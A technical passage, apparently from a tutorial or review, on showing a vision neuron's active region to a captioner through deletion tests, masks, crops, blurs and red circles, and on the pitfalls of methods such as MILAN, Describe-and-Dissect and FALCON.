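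Gradients, KernelSHAP and AttnLRP can rank the same patches differently, and so can two sets of LRP rules. Turning an attribution map into a mask or crop still requires a cut-off, which raises the same difficulties as for activation maps. SemanticLens's 1% and Achtibat and colleagues' 40% cut-offs are both fractions of the map's own maximum, so, like Otsu's method, they don't account for whether the neuron is only weakly active.

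An attribution map can also look convincing and be wrong. It needs testing on the model as much as an activation map does.

### Deleting the region

The simplest test is to cover the marked region, run the image through the model again and see whether the activation falls. If it was a before and is a′ afterwards, the relative drop is

(a − a′) / a

If covering the marked region lowers the neuron's activation from 10 to 3, the relative drop is 0.7. Any large cover changes the image, so the researcher should also cover a region of the same size elsewhere. If that lowers the activation from 10 to 4, the marked region affects the neuron only slightly more than the other region does.

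The cover has to go on the input image, because setting the unit's own activation to zero at the marked location would produce a drop whether or not that part of the image drives the neuron. It's also safer to record the highest activation anywhere on the map than the activation at the original location. If someone covers the patch of sky where a register neuron is active, the outlier may move to another patch of sky. The activation at the original location would then fall, which would wrongly suggest that the neuron was responding to the sky there.

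Covering everything except the region gives a second measurement, and the two together separate cases that look identical on an activation map:

| Region covered | Everything else covered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation falls | Stays high | The evidence is in the region |
| Activation falls | Falls | The unit needs both the region and its surroundings |
| Stays high | Falls | The evidence is elsewhere |
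| Stays high | Stays high | Either part is enough, as with two dogs and one dog marked |

A unit for branches should give the first result, whether or not a bird is present. The unit that is active on grass only when animals are nearby should give the second. "Despair" would probably give the third.

The choice of cover can spoil the test. If the region follows the outline of a branch against a bright sky, painting it black leaves the silhouette of a branch, and the unit may stay as active as before. Hard edges can also activate units that react to lines or corners. A rectangle, a heavy blur or a fill that continues the surrounding sky avoids the silhouette, and it's worth trying two covers to see whether the results match. Covering everything except the region is riskier, because the model was probably trained on few images that are mostly blank. The early steps of the insertion test have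 the same weakness.

With the control, the test takes three extra forward passes per exemplar, or 45 for a unit with 15 exemplars, and needs no gradients or special rules. It can also help choose between two attribution methods that give different maps. The tester marks regions of equal area from each map, covers them in turn, and keeps the method whose region causes the larger drop in activation. Moving a small cover across the image also produces a crude attribution map, which takes 49 passes for a 7-by-7 grid. This map will miss evidence that occurs twice in the image, because the unit stays active when only one copy is covered.

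## Masking everything outside the region

Covering everything except the active region shows whether the region alone can activate the unit. The same covered image can also serve as the display. If x is the image, m is the mask (1 inside the region and 0 outside) and c is the fill, the captioner receives

x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ c

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. With a black fill, c is 0 and the formula reduces to the image multiplied by the mask. A captioner that receives only the branch has no bird to name, but it does receive a large area of fill and an edge that were never in the photograph.

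### Fill, edge and grid

Black is the most common fill. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, trace its popularity to the idea that inputs near zero are neutral, and call the choice arbitrary. For many networks black isn't zero, because the software first subtracts the average colour of the training images. Multiplying by the mask before that step gives a black fill, but multiplying after it gives the average colour, a dull grey-brown for ordinary photographs. Two researchers who both "multiply the image by the mask" can therefore show a model different pictures.

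Any fill can blend into the region. A black cat loses its outline on a black fill, as does snow on a white fill. Bright magenta contrasts with nearly everything, but a captioner is more likely to mention it.

A hard edge switches from image to fill between adjacent pixels, which creates a sharp line around the region. A soft edge lowers m gradually from 1 to 0, which removes the line but leaves some of the surroundings visible in the faded border.

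The mask can follow pixels or whole patches. A pixel-level mask made by bilinear upsampling has smooth curves, while a patch-level mask is made of squares. Gemma 3's encoder uses patches 14 pixels wide, so a twig 5 pixels wide running straight across a patch fills about a third of it. A patch-level mask of the twig is therefore a staircase of squares that mostly show sky or leaves.

### MILAN applies the mask inside the captioner

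MILAN's captioner never receives a blacked-out picture. According to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, each whole exemplar goes through ResNet-101, an image classifier whose weights stay fixed. MILAN takes the grids of channel values from the first convolutional layer and from each of the four later stages, shrinks the mask to the size of each grid, and computes for every channel c

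v_c = Σ_p m_p g_c(p)

where g_c(p) is the channel's value at location p and m_p is the mask there. The five layers have 3,904 channels between them, so each exemplar becomes a list of 3,904 numbers and each unit has 15 such lists. A small recurrent network then writes the caption one word at a time, deciding at each word how much weight to give each exemplar.

The captioner can use colours and edges from the early layers and objects from the late ones. It also receives some information about the region's size, because the formula adds up values instead of averaging them, so a larger region tends to give larger numbers. However, plain bilinear shrinking of the mask to a 7-by-7 grid samples it only near the centre of each cell, so a small region away from the centre can disappear from the last layer while remaining in the first.

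Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote MILAN's training captions. They first had to pass a short test in which they chose the best description for two units. They were then asked to summarise in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions of the 15 exemplars. They were told that the regions might show several different things and that they should not mention the highlighting. A description took about 30 seconds.

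The three people describing a unit often chose different kinds of words. Highlighting showed them where to look, but they still had to decide whether to name the object or the pattern. For one unit in AlexNet, they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement between people with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network.

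MILAN's masking also lets some of the surroundings through, because the receptive fields in ResNet-101's late layers extend beyond the mask. Hernandez and colleagues wanted the captioner to attend mostly, but not exclusively, to the active region. They list one unit, which a person described as "the crowd" and MILAN described as "athletes", as a failure in which MILAN mistook the context for the region. A mask over pixels would have completely hidden any athletes outside the region.

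### Matching masked exemplars to a list of phrases

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, do multiply the image by the mask. They build the mask from covering tests instead of an activation map, moving a cover across each of a unit's top images 3 pixels at a time and recording

|f(covered copy) − f(original)|

where f is the unit's activation. They average the positions of the covers, weighted by these differences, and turn the result into a mask. The price is roughly 5,000 forward passes for one image 224 pixels wide, assuming a small cover. The absolute value also gives equal weight to places that raise the activation and places that suppress it, so a mask could include something that the unit reacts against.

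To get candidate phrases, Zhao and colleagues ask GPT-3 for features that help to distinguish each class in the dataset. CLIP then scores every phrase v against every masked exemplar, and the unit gets the phrases with the highest average

s(v) = (1/n) Σ_i φ(x′_i, v)

where φ is CLIP's similarity score and n is the number of masked exemplars. For one vision transformer unit, the result was "a clock face with numbers or markings".

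A fixed list of phrases offers some protection against the fill, because CLIP can't return "black background" if that phrase isn't on the list. But the fill still affects every score and could favour phrases about dark or isolated things.

There is little evidence that the phrases are right. Zhao and colleagues had five people describe the same masked images and report high agreement, but they give only examples, not an agreement score. They also removed a unit they had labelled "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado" and found that the classifier's accuracy on guacamole fell by 84%. This supports that label but is weaker evidence for the method in general. GPT-3 wrote the phrases from the class names, so they include suitable ones for units that matter to a class, but may include none for a unit that reacts to, say, diagonal lines.

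### Black masks for a large vision-language model

In each of a feature's five exemplars, Zhang and colleagues leave the most active patches visible and paint the others black. They prompt LLaVA-OneVision-72B to describe only the highlighted regions, and to give no description if only "a few scattered spots" are visible.

They scored a subset of 5,000 features in three ways. For IoU, a language model shortened the caption, a segmentation system marked everything in the image that matched the shortened caption, and they compared the marked area with the active region. The CLIP score measures how well the caption and image match. For consistency, GPT-4o and human experts judged whether the caption fitted the highlighted area.

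| Kind of caption | IoU | CLIP score | CLIP score, random images | Consistency, GPT-4o | Consistency, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
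| All | 0.20 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Materials do best by a wide margin, which makes sense for a mask, because a patch of brick or fur fills the visible squares and is recognisable without its surroundings. People rejected 40% of the captions that named parts or colours. A part is hard to recognise without the rest of the object, and a captioner that can't identify a fragment can only name its colour. Zhang and colleagues sorted the features by their captions, so a branch feature captioned "brown" would count as a colour feature.

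These differences are only suggestive. The human figures come from 60 captions, each judged by two experts, or about 20 judgements per kind if the samples were evenly spread. The low IoU for colours may also come from the segmentation system, which is designed to find named things. GPT-4o was far more lenient than people on the two kinds that people liked least, although it judged a larger sample. A researcher who relies on a model to check masked captions could miss many mistakes.

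Almost any sensible caption of the exemplars will fit them better than it fits five unrelated images, so beating the random baseline doesn't show whether black masks were a good choice. Testing that choice requires comparing different displays on the same features, as Ferrando and colleagues did with masks and heatmaps.

### What blanked-out regions do to image models

*Missingness bias* is error caused by the way someone blanks out part of an image, rather than by the loss of what was there. Jain and colleagues measured it by blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. As they removed more squares, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. This happened even when they removed the least important squares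 first. For a photograph of a flatworm with random squares missing, the network predicted "crossword puzzle", which the mask resembles.

Jain and colleagues tried changing the colour of the hidden squares to the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, but this hardly helped. Blurring the squares reduced the bias without removing it. It also let information through, since the researchers could still roughly recognise photographs that were blurred all over. Very large squares did less harm than small ones. Irregular pieces that followed the contours of the image still caused substantial bias, so the square grid wasn't the only cause.

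Most of these masks were scattered, while a neuron's active region is often a single piece. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests that scattered removal is worse because the pattern of holes can add misleading information. But when Jain and colleagues also blacked out people in about 21,600 everyday photographs, a ResNet-50's predictions about the other objects were more likely to change than a vision transformer's. A neuron mask also hides much more than a quarter of the image. In the 49-cell example, Otsu's method keeps 8.2% of the image, and fill replaces 91.8%.

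Vision transformers cope better. With black squares, a small vision transformer showed much less bias than the ResNet-50, and it did better still when Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the hidden patches, so that the model received no fill at all. The bias doesn't disappear, however. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found it in vision transformers trained on medical images. One correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan, then answered "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on whole images:

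bias = Σ_c P_masked(c) log(P_masked(c) / P_whole(c))

If a model outputs "tumour" for half of the unmasked scans but only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The bias would be 0 if the two frequencies were identical.

Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by training a small linear layer on the classifier's output scores, so that the classifier's prediction for a masked image matches its prediction for the whole image. This would defeat the purpose of a neuron mask, which is meant to change the prediction from "bird" to "branch".

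All of these image experiments tested classifiers, not vision-language models that write captions. Many current captioners use a vision transformer as their image encoder, so masking probably affects them less than it affects a ResNet-50. Their training data may also have included many cut-out objects on plain backgrounds. But captioners aren't limited to a fixed set of classes, so they can describe the fill itself.

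Researchers can check whether the fill colour affects their captioner by masking the same exemplars with black, grey and white and comparing the captions. The visible region is identical each time, so any consistent difference comes from the fill. Captioning the black version twice shows how much the wording varies by chance. If they have access to the captioner's internals and the rest of the model accepts an incomplete grid, they could delete the hidden tokens instead. Jain and colleagues delete a token if any part of its patch should be hidden. That rule would delete a thin twig along with its surroundings if the mask followed the twig pixel by pixel.

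### How the failures appear in captions

When the captioner describes the fill or the edge, unrelated units get the same words, such as "dark background", "night scene", "pixelated squares" and "collage". A prompt can tell the captioner to ignore the black area, as Zhang and colleagues' prompt in effect does, but the image encoder often processes the picture before the prompt has any influence. Deleting these words from the captions afterwards can remove correct descriptions, because some units do react to dark scenes or grids. If "night scene" becomes "foggy scene" when the fill changes to grey, the words came from the fill.

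The outline of a mask can also reveal an object that the mask hides. Suppose a unit is active on the sky around a bird. The mask keeps the sky and blacks out the bird, which leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the caption says "silhouette of a bird in flight". A caption that names something none of the visible pixels show is a sign of this error. A related error can occur when a unit reacts to feather texture and its region covers the whole bird. The region's shape then suggests "bird", even though the unit would react equally to a loose feather.

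A coarse map makes both mistakes unlikely. A bird 100 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image spans about three cells of a 7-by-7 map, too few to show its shape. On Gemma 3's 64-by-64 grid, a bird 300 pixels wide spans about 21 patches, and its outline is easy to recognise. Replacing that outline with a rectangle, or with a rougher shape of similar area, shows whether the caption depended on the outline.

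A small fragment can be hard to recognise, so the captioner may call a branch "brown lines" or "rope". If the captions differ from one exemplar to the next, the fragments are probably too small. The researcher can widen the mask by one patch in every direction and caption the exemplars again. A change from "brown lines" to "branches" suggests that the first mask was too tight, but a change to "birds" may only mean that the bird has come back into view. Achtibat and colleagues crop the image before blacking it out, which at least makes the fragment larger.

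How much such mistakes matter depends on what the captions are for. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general vision-language model, to label SAE features from the image regions that activate them most. It then grouped the features by the meaning of their labels into 64 clusters, which the system uses to decide which features to strengthen for a given question. Labelling a branch feature "twig" would do little harm, but labelling it "brown lines" could put it in a cluster of colours and patterns, and the system might then fail to strengthen it for a question about trees.

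### When a mask is enough

Masking suits a unit if the evidence for its activation lies inside the region and is recognisable without the rest of the picture. Running the masked exemplars back through the unit's model tests the first condition. Repeating the test with a second fill is most useful for convolutional networks, where missingness bias is strongest.

The second condition depends on the captioner, and a few trial captions will usually show whether it is met. Dog noses, wheels, printed words, brick and plaid cloth are still easy to recognize after masking. For these units, hiding the surroundings removes the most likely source of error and has little downside. The unit that reacts to grass only near animals fails the first condition, and a branch unit may fail the second if its region is only a thin brown diagonal.

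## Cropping the image to the region

The researcher draws a rectangle around the active region and gives the captioner only the part of the image inside it. Unlike a mask, a crop leaves no fill for the captioner to describe and no outline, such as a bird's, for it to recognise. The captioner has also probably seen many close-ups in training. But few active regions are rectangular, so a crop usually shows some background that a mask would have hidden.

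### What the rectangle lets in

In the 49-cell example, Otsu's method keeps four cells. If they form a 2-by-2 block, the crop is 64 by 64 pixels and contains exactly what a mask would have left visible. If they lie along a diagonal, touching only at their corners, the smallest rectangle around them is 128 by 128 pixels, and three-quarters of it is background. (Software that treats the four cells as separate pieces would produce four crops, each 32 pixels wide.)

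A rectangular crop fits thin, diagonal objects worst. A straight branch 200 pixels long and 10 pixels wide fills its rectangle completely if it's horizontal. Tilted to 45 degrees, it needs a square about 148 pixels wide and fills only 9% of it. A bird perched halfway along the branch would probably be inside the crop, and would take up more of the frame than in the original photograph.

A researcher can also let in background on purpose, by adding a margin called *padding* on each side of the rectangle. For a 2-by-2 block near the middle of the image, a little padding changes the picture a lot:

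| Padding on each side | Crop (pixels) | Share of the image shown | Share of the crop inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 × 64 | 8.2% | 100% |
| 16 | 96 × 96 | 18.4% | 44% |
| 32 | 128 × 128 | 32.7% | 25% |
| 64 | 192 × 192 | 73.5% | 11% |

If the block lies on a branch, the first crop might show only bark. The second might add the edges of the branch and a leaf, which would be enough to recognise the branch. The third might include the bird's feet, and the fourth might show the whole bird.

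The receptive field gives an upper limit for padding, since nothing beyond it can affect the active cells. This limit is useful in the early layers. A unit at the end of ResNet-50's first group of layers has a receptive field 35 pixels wide and cells 4 pixels wide, so 16 pixels of padding covers everything that could have affected the unit. The limit is too large to help in the late layers. The last map of VGG-16 has a 212-pixel receptive field and 32-pixel cells, which would mean 90 pixels of padding and a crop larger than the image. For these layers, the researcher has to guess the padding or use an attribution map, as SemanticLens does.

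A fixed margin also enlarges small regions proportionally more than large ones. Adding 16 pixels on each side quadruples the area of a 32-pixel square but increases the area of a 192-pixel square by only about a third. Setting the margin as a percentage of the rectangle's width avoids this, but it gives very little context to the smallest regions, which tend to need it most.

The shape of the crop can also cause problems, because many image encoders take square input. Some software stretches the crop to fit. If the crop is 192 pixels wide and 32 high, this stretches a horizontal branch six times as much in height as in width, and the branch could look like a tree trunk. Other software, including CLIP's standard preprocessing, scales the shorter side and cuts a square from the middle, which would keep only a sixth of the branch. Extending the rectangle to a square before cropping prevents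 both problems, but it adds 160 rows of pixels, which may contain other objects, such as a bird on the branch.

### Attention cropping

Bai and colleagues call the first step of their method, Describe-and-Dissect, *attention cropping*, although it uses activation maps rather than transformer attention. The step crops each of a unit's top images to the largest rectangles around the pieces that pass Otsu's cut-off, skipping any rectangle whose IoU with an earlier crop reaches a limit η.

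The overlap limit is meant to stop a single photograph from supplying several almost identical exemplars, which would make whatever else was in that photograph look like a property of the unit. Bai and colleagues write that they use η = 4 in all experiments. That can't be right, because IoU never exceeds 1, so a limit of 4 would allow even two identical rectangles. They may have meant 0.4, but this is a guess. An earlier version of the paper, *Describe-and-Dissect* (2024), describes the same steps but gives no value for η. Anyone reproducing the method should look for the value in the released code.

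Even a limit of 0.4 would allow considerable overlap. Two 64-pixel squares, one shifted sideways by half its width, have an IoU of 0.33, so both would stay. A 32-pixel square entirely inside a 64-pixel one has an IoU of 0.25, so the captioner could receive the same detail twice at different sizes.

### Running the crops back through the network

In attention cropping, Bai and colleagues add the crops to the original image collection, run them through the unit's model, and rank crops and whole images together by the mean of the activation map. Only the highest-ranked images become exemplars for the captioner. If the unit's activation depended on something outside the rectangle, it should fall on the crop, and the crop should drop out of the ranking. This resembles covering everything except the region, but it needs no fill and so avoids missingness bias.

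The test detects crops that are too tight but not ones that are too loose, because a rectangle containing both the branch and the bird will still activate a branch unit. A crop of the right region can also fail the test, since enlarging a small region changes its scale and the unit may react only to twigs of a certain thickness.

Using the mean makes the test weaker than it sounds. The example map has a mean of 0.78 because 40 of its 49 cells are zero. A crop around the 2-by-2 block keeps only the cells with values 10, 6, 6 and 6, so if the unit responds to the crop as it did to the original, the mean rises to 7. Even if the activation fell by 80%, the crop would have a mean of 1.4 and still rank above the original photograph. It would rank below crops from other images that had kept their activation. But if the unit depends on what surrounds the region, all of its crops may weaken together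 and still outrank the whole images that include those surroundings.

Comparing the highest activation on the crop with the highest activation on its source image would avoid this problem, because removing empty background doesn't raise a maximum. A researcher could then keep only crops whose highest activation is at least, say, half that of the source image.

The ranking favours crops most strongly for units with small, sharp peaks. If a unit is moderately active across an entire foggy scene, cropping barely changes the mean, so whole images can keep their places in the ranking. The pool adapts somewhat to the unit, unlike a fixed choice of crops or whole images.

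### "Blue" or "aquatic"

Bai and colleagues give two examples of why they keep the whole images. For unit 64 in layer 1 (their name for the first group of layers), the crops show only "blue", while the whole images show that the exemplars are "aquatic". For unit 120 in layer 3, the crops cover such small areas that the captioner tends to produce spurious descriptions, and two whole images at the end of the set make "canine" much clearer.

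The second example is more convincing. In ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, the two networks Bai and colleagues mainly study, a layer-3 unit has a receptive field more than 200 pixels wide, so its activation could depend on most of a dog. But "canine" may still be too broad if the small crops all showed the same part of the dog.

The first example is doubtful. A layer-1 unit in these networks has a receptive field of at most 43 pixels, less than a fifth of the width of a standard 224-pixel input. It can respond to blue, and perhaps to ripples, but it can't detect that the blue is part of an ocean with a shark in it. "Blue" may therefore describe the unit better than "aquatic", even though "aquatic" is accurate for the photographs. Bai and colleagues count the change as an improvement, but it could equally be contextual bias, reintroduced by using whole images. Testing the unit on images of a blue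 wall and a grey sea would help to decide between the two.

Describe-and-Dissect reports a failure case that looks like the same problem. According to the paper, unit 515 in layer 3 probably responds to animal ears, but the method missed the ears and added the word "resting". A tight crop of an ear gives little sign of whether the animal is resting, so the word probably came from an image that showed more of the body.

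### The missing score for cropping

Bai and colleagues tested attention cropping by running the method with and without the crops. They conclude that cropping removes spurious features and improves the candidate descriptions, but their evidence is a set of examples they chose because cropping helped. The *Describe-and-Dissect* project page shows one such comparison, for unit 475 in layer 3. Neither source reports a score or how often cropping made no difference or made the description worse.

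Describe-and-Dissect reports scores for other parts of its method, including the step that chooses the final description. After writing five candidate descriptions, it uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make ten pictures of each, and runs the pictures through the unit's model. It then chooses the candidate whose pictures activate the unit strongly and resemble the original exemplars. In 400 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, this step raised the average from 3.84 to 3.97. It could also correct some mistakes caused by loose crops, such as labeling a branch unit "bird", since pictures of birds in flight shouldn't activate that unit. But if most of the generated birds are on branches, the method could still choose "bird".

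The larger human study can't isolate the effect of cropping either. Raters saw ten exemplars of each unit and compared descriptions from four methods. Bai and colleagues left the active regions unmarked because, they say, the crops provide similar information. Raters chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best in 51% of ratings on ResNet-50 and 55% on ResNet-18, more than twice the share of any other method. But the exemplars came from Describe-and-Dissect's ranking, so raters judged its descriptions against the images it had used to write them, while the other three methods had worked from different images. Bai and colleagues warn that the choice of images and highlighting affects such studies, and that readers should treat the results with caution.

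Automatic scores also have problems. Bai and colleagues compared descriptions with the class names of ResNet-50's output units, whose roles are known. But an output unit gives one number for the whole image, so it has no activation map to crop from. They also tried the human descriptions that Hernandez and colleagues collected for MILAN. Calling every unit "depictions" scored higher on average than any of the description methods, so scores against those descriptions can't show whether a crop helped. The comparison of displays by Ferrando and colleagues can't show this either, because it covers masks and heatmaps but not crops.

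A fair test would have the same captioner describe the same units from crops only, from whole images only, and from a mixture. Images generated from each description could then be shown to the network to see which description's images activate the unit most, and Describe-and-Dissect already has the tools to do this. Separate results for early and late layers would be best, because the "aquatic" and "canine" examples suggest that whole images may harm descriptions for one and help them for the other.

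### FALCON

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, introduced FALCON, which describes units entirely from crops of their top images. Most of the units they study are entries in a model's final list of numbers, so there is no grid to threshold. They get a map using *GradCAM*, which combines the channels of a convolutional layer according to how strongly each affects the unit. If A_c(p) is the value of channel c at location p and h is the unit's activation, the map is

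G(p) = max(0, Σ_c w_c A_c(p))

where w_c is the gradient of h with respect to channel c, averaged over locations. In a standard ResNet, each final entry is simply the average of one channel in the last grid. Applied to that grid, GradCAM gives this channel a weight of 1/49 on a 7-by-7 map and every other channel a weight of zero. The result is the ordinary activation map divided by 49, so despite the gradients, the crop would show where the unit is active and not what caused the activation.

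Kalibhat and colleagues threshold the map, crop each image to the part that passes, and use CLIP to find the five closest captions for each crop in LAION-400m, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They break the captions into words and score each word w by

score(w) = (1/n) Σ_q max_p C_{q,p}(w)

Here n is the number of crops. C_{q,p}(w) is CLIP's similarity between crop q and its caption p if the caption contains w, and zero otherwise. A word scores well if it appears in closely matching captions for most of the crops. For a unit active on komondors, large white dogs with corded coats, the top words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

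The crops contain white dogs, so cropping can't remove the words "white" and "dog". FALCON therefore looks for contrasting images, which resemble the exemplars in their activations on all the model's other units but have a low activation on the unit being described. It discards any word that these images produce. For the komondor unit, the contrasting images showed other white dogs, so FALCON discarded "white" and "dog" and kept the four more specific words. If the collection has enough images of birds without branches, the same step could remove "bird" from the description of a branch unit, even when every crop contains part of a bird.

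Discarding words that appear in the contrasting images' captions can also remove accurate words. A unit might require both white fur and a corded coat, in which case "white" belongs in the description even though other white dogs don't activate the unit. The contrasting images stay uncropped, so their captions can mention anything in the scene, and FALCON discards those words too. This favours words for the object over words for its setting.

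Bai and colleagues object that crops confine FALCON to local concepts. They credit the point to Kalibhat and colleagues, but the end of that paper lists only other limitations, such as images of a kind that CLIP doesn't know. Kalibhat and colleagues treat the narrow view as an advantage because it lets them divide one photograph among several units. In their example with a small aircraft, the words for one crop include "nose" and the words for another include "tail". Whole images would probably have produced "aircraft" both times.

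The objection applies when the activation is in a small area and the evidence is spread more widely, as with the unit that is active on grass only near animals. It doesn't apply when a unit is active across a whole scene, because the crop is then nearly the whole image. For one unit, FALCON's words include "red curtain", "theatre" and "cinema stage", which describe the setting as well as the cloth. But FALCON doesn't run the crops back through the unit's model or do anything equivalent, so it can't detect when a crop has removed the evidence.

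Participants in two studies mostly approved of FALCON's words. In the first, they saw the crops and the contrasting images and picked out words that didn't fit, which left 84% of the words. In the second, which covered 115 units, participants preferred FALCON's words 86% of the time and MILAN's descriptions 13% of the time. But they were choosing the words that described the top images and not the contrasting ones, and only FALCON had used the contrasting images to produce its words. Neither study tested whether the crops were in the right place.

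The results also cover only the easier units. Kalibhat and colleagues require more than ten images above a high activation threshold, and only roughly 20% of the units meet this requirement. In *CoSy* (2024), a comparison of description methods, FALCON could handle only layers 2 to 4 of a ResNet-18. This excludes layer 1, where the receptive field is smallest and a tight crop loses the least.

For some of the remaining units, Kalibhat and colleagues describe pairs of units. They take images that strongly activate both units and crop them to the area where the two maps overlap. One unit was active on both fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals. The images it shared with a second unit showed morel mushrooms, and those it shared with a third showed coral reefs. Cropping to the overlap narrows the display further, but the larger gain probably comes from choosing images that have more in common.

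### Full, cropped, and cropped-and-masked exemplars

A crop can be combined with a mask. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) shows exemplars for three units in three versions: the full photograph, the crop, and the crop with its less relevant parts darkened. In the full photographs, it's hard to tell what the exemplars have in common. Cropping removes most of the distractions, and darkening removes some of those left inside the crop. The comparison is visual and meant for human readers, with no captioner or score.

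PURE splits a unit that reacts to unrelated things, such as shaggy dogs and mazes, into several "virtual" units. It groups the unit's exemplars according to which units in the previous layer contributed to the activation. To check the groups, Dreyer and colleagues use CLIP and DINOv2 to measure how similar the images are. Full photographs would make this check unreliable, because two exemplars could differ only in their backgrounds.

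They make the crops from LRP attribution maps, with the 1% cut-off that SemanticLens also used a year later, but blur the maps differently for people and for models. For people, the 51-pixel filter can spread a value up to 25 pixels in each direction, which acts as padding. For CLIP and DINOv2, the 5-pixel filter spreads values by at most 2 pixels, so the models usually get less margin than people do. The models also get no darkening, for the same reason as in SemanticLens.

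Cropping is meant to keep unrelated objects from affecting how similar a unit's exemplars appear. For example, the exemplars for a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon also contain aeroplanes and boats. These objects lowered the similarity when Dreyer and colleagues compared the network's activations on the full images. Similarity was higher when they used CLIP to compare only the crops. Because the two comparisons used different models as well as different images, they don't show how much of the increase came from cropping.

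Even a well-placed crop may not stop a captioner from naming the object. Another unit seemed to react to triangular shapes, including the ears of dogs and the sails of toy windmills. CLIP put the dogs in one group and the windmills in another, although it had received only the crops. A cropped ear is still easy to recognise as part of a dog, and cropping doesn't make its triangular shape more obvious.

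## Blurred surroundings, outlines and heatmap overlays

When a neuron is active on the branch in a photograph of a bird, a blur, an outline or a heatmap overlay marks the branch but leaves the bird in the picture, unlike a mask or a crop. The captioner keeps the context, but it has to detect the mark, work out which pixels it refers to, and describe those pixels instead of the bird. The mark also has to keep the branch recognizable, which is difficult if a heatmap covers it in red.

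Most of the evidence on blurs and outlines comes from experiments in which CLIP had to find the object that a phrase refers to, or match a marked spot with one of a few given names. Those experiments show whether a mark can direct a model to a location, but not whether a captioner would describe a neuron correctly.

### Blur and greyscale

Blurring the surroundings uses the same formula as masking, with a blurred copy of the photograph as the fill:

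x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ (G_σ ∗ x)

Here G_σ ∗ x is the image after a Gaussian blur of width σ, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A pattern that repeats every λ pixels keeps a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/λ²) of its contrast. With σ = 5, stripes 10 pixels apart keep less than 1%, while a pattern that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 95%. The blur removes the detail of the bird's feathers but leaves a bird-shaped patch that a captioner could still recognise as a bird. Raising σ to 30 would cut the larger pattern to 17%, making the display close to a mask with a multicoloured fill.

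Photographers often blur backgrounds, so a captioner was probably trained on many pictures that look like this. As a side effect, the blur will probably add words such as "close-up" to the captions of unrelated units. The blurred copy of the image also contains the region itself, so the region's colours spread outwards and a red berry, for example, gets a pink halo. Filling the region with the surrounding colours before blurring prevents this.

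Greyscale removes the colour from everything outside the region but keeps shapes and textures, so a bird there stays as recognisable as before. If the region is already grey, such as a road, greyscale doesn't visibly mark it. A red kettle in the region becomes the only red thing in the picture, whether the unit reacts to its colour or its shape. If the unit reacts to the shape, the caption may then be about the colour instead.

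Fine-Grained Visual Prompting, a 2023 method by Yang and colleagues, blurs everything outside an object's mask, which marks the object more precisely than a circle or a box. *Segment, Select, Correct* (2023) chooses between candidate masks by blurring the surroundings of each one and keeping the mask whose blurred image CLIP matches best with a phrase. Both methods locate whole objects, which have clean edges. An activation mask on a coarse grid may cut a branch in half and include a square of sky, so the boundary between sharp and blurred areas would not follow the outline of anything in the scene.

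*RESAnything* (2025) is also a segmentation method, but it comes closer to captioning because a multimodal language model writes text about each region. When the blur was the only mark, the model had trouble identifying where the sharp region ended and got locations wrong. Adding an outline to a close-up of the region made the boundary clearer, but the outline's colour could change the attributes the model reported. The final method combines a box drawn on the whole image with a close-up of the region.

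### The red circle

The best-known mark is a plain red circle. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) compared it with cropping on photographs of birds with the names and positions of their body parts already marked. CLIP scored every name against every position, shown either as a crop or as a circle on the whole photograph. The table gives the percentage of correct matches; random guessing gets 8.2%.

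| Task | Crop | Red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Find the position for a name | 15.8 | 46.5 |
| Find the name for a position | 18.7 | 29.5 |
| Find the position, names and positions paired off | 25.5 | 58.2 |
| Find the name, names and positions paired off | 25.8 | 56.5 |

In the last two rows, the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm adjusts the scores so that each name goes with one position. Shtedritski and colleagues conclude that marking works much better than cropping, possibly because it keeps the context.

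Describing a neuron is most like the task in the second row, because the position is known, the name is not, and there are no other positions to help rule names out. In that row, the circle's lead over the crop shrinks from 31 percentage points to 11, probably because some names fit a photograph of a bird well wherever the circle is. If "beak" gets a high score at every position, CLIP can still find the right position for "beak", but it may wrongly choose "beak" as the name for a circled wing. A captioner has the same difficulty, but with the whole language to choose from instead of a short list.

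They also tested *referring expressions*, phrases that pick out one object in a photograph. On one collection, the circle found the right person 63.9% of the time, compared with 50.1% for an earlier crop-based method. For other objects, the figures were 45.4% and 43.9%. A second collection showed the same pattern, so the circle's advantage may be much smaller for branches and wheels.

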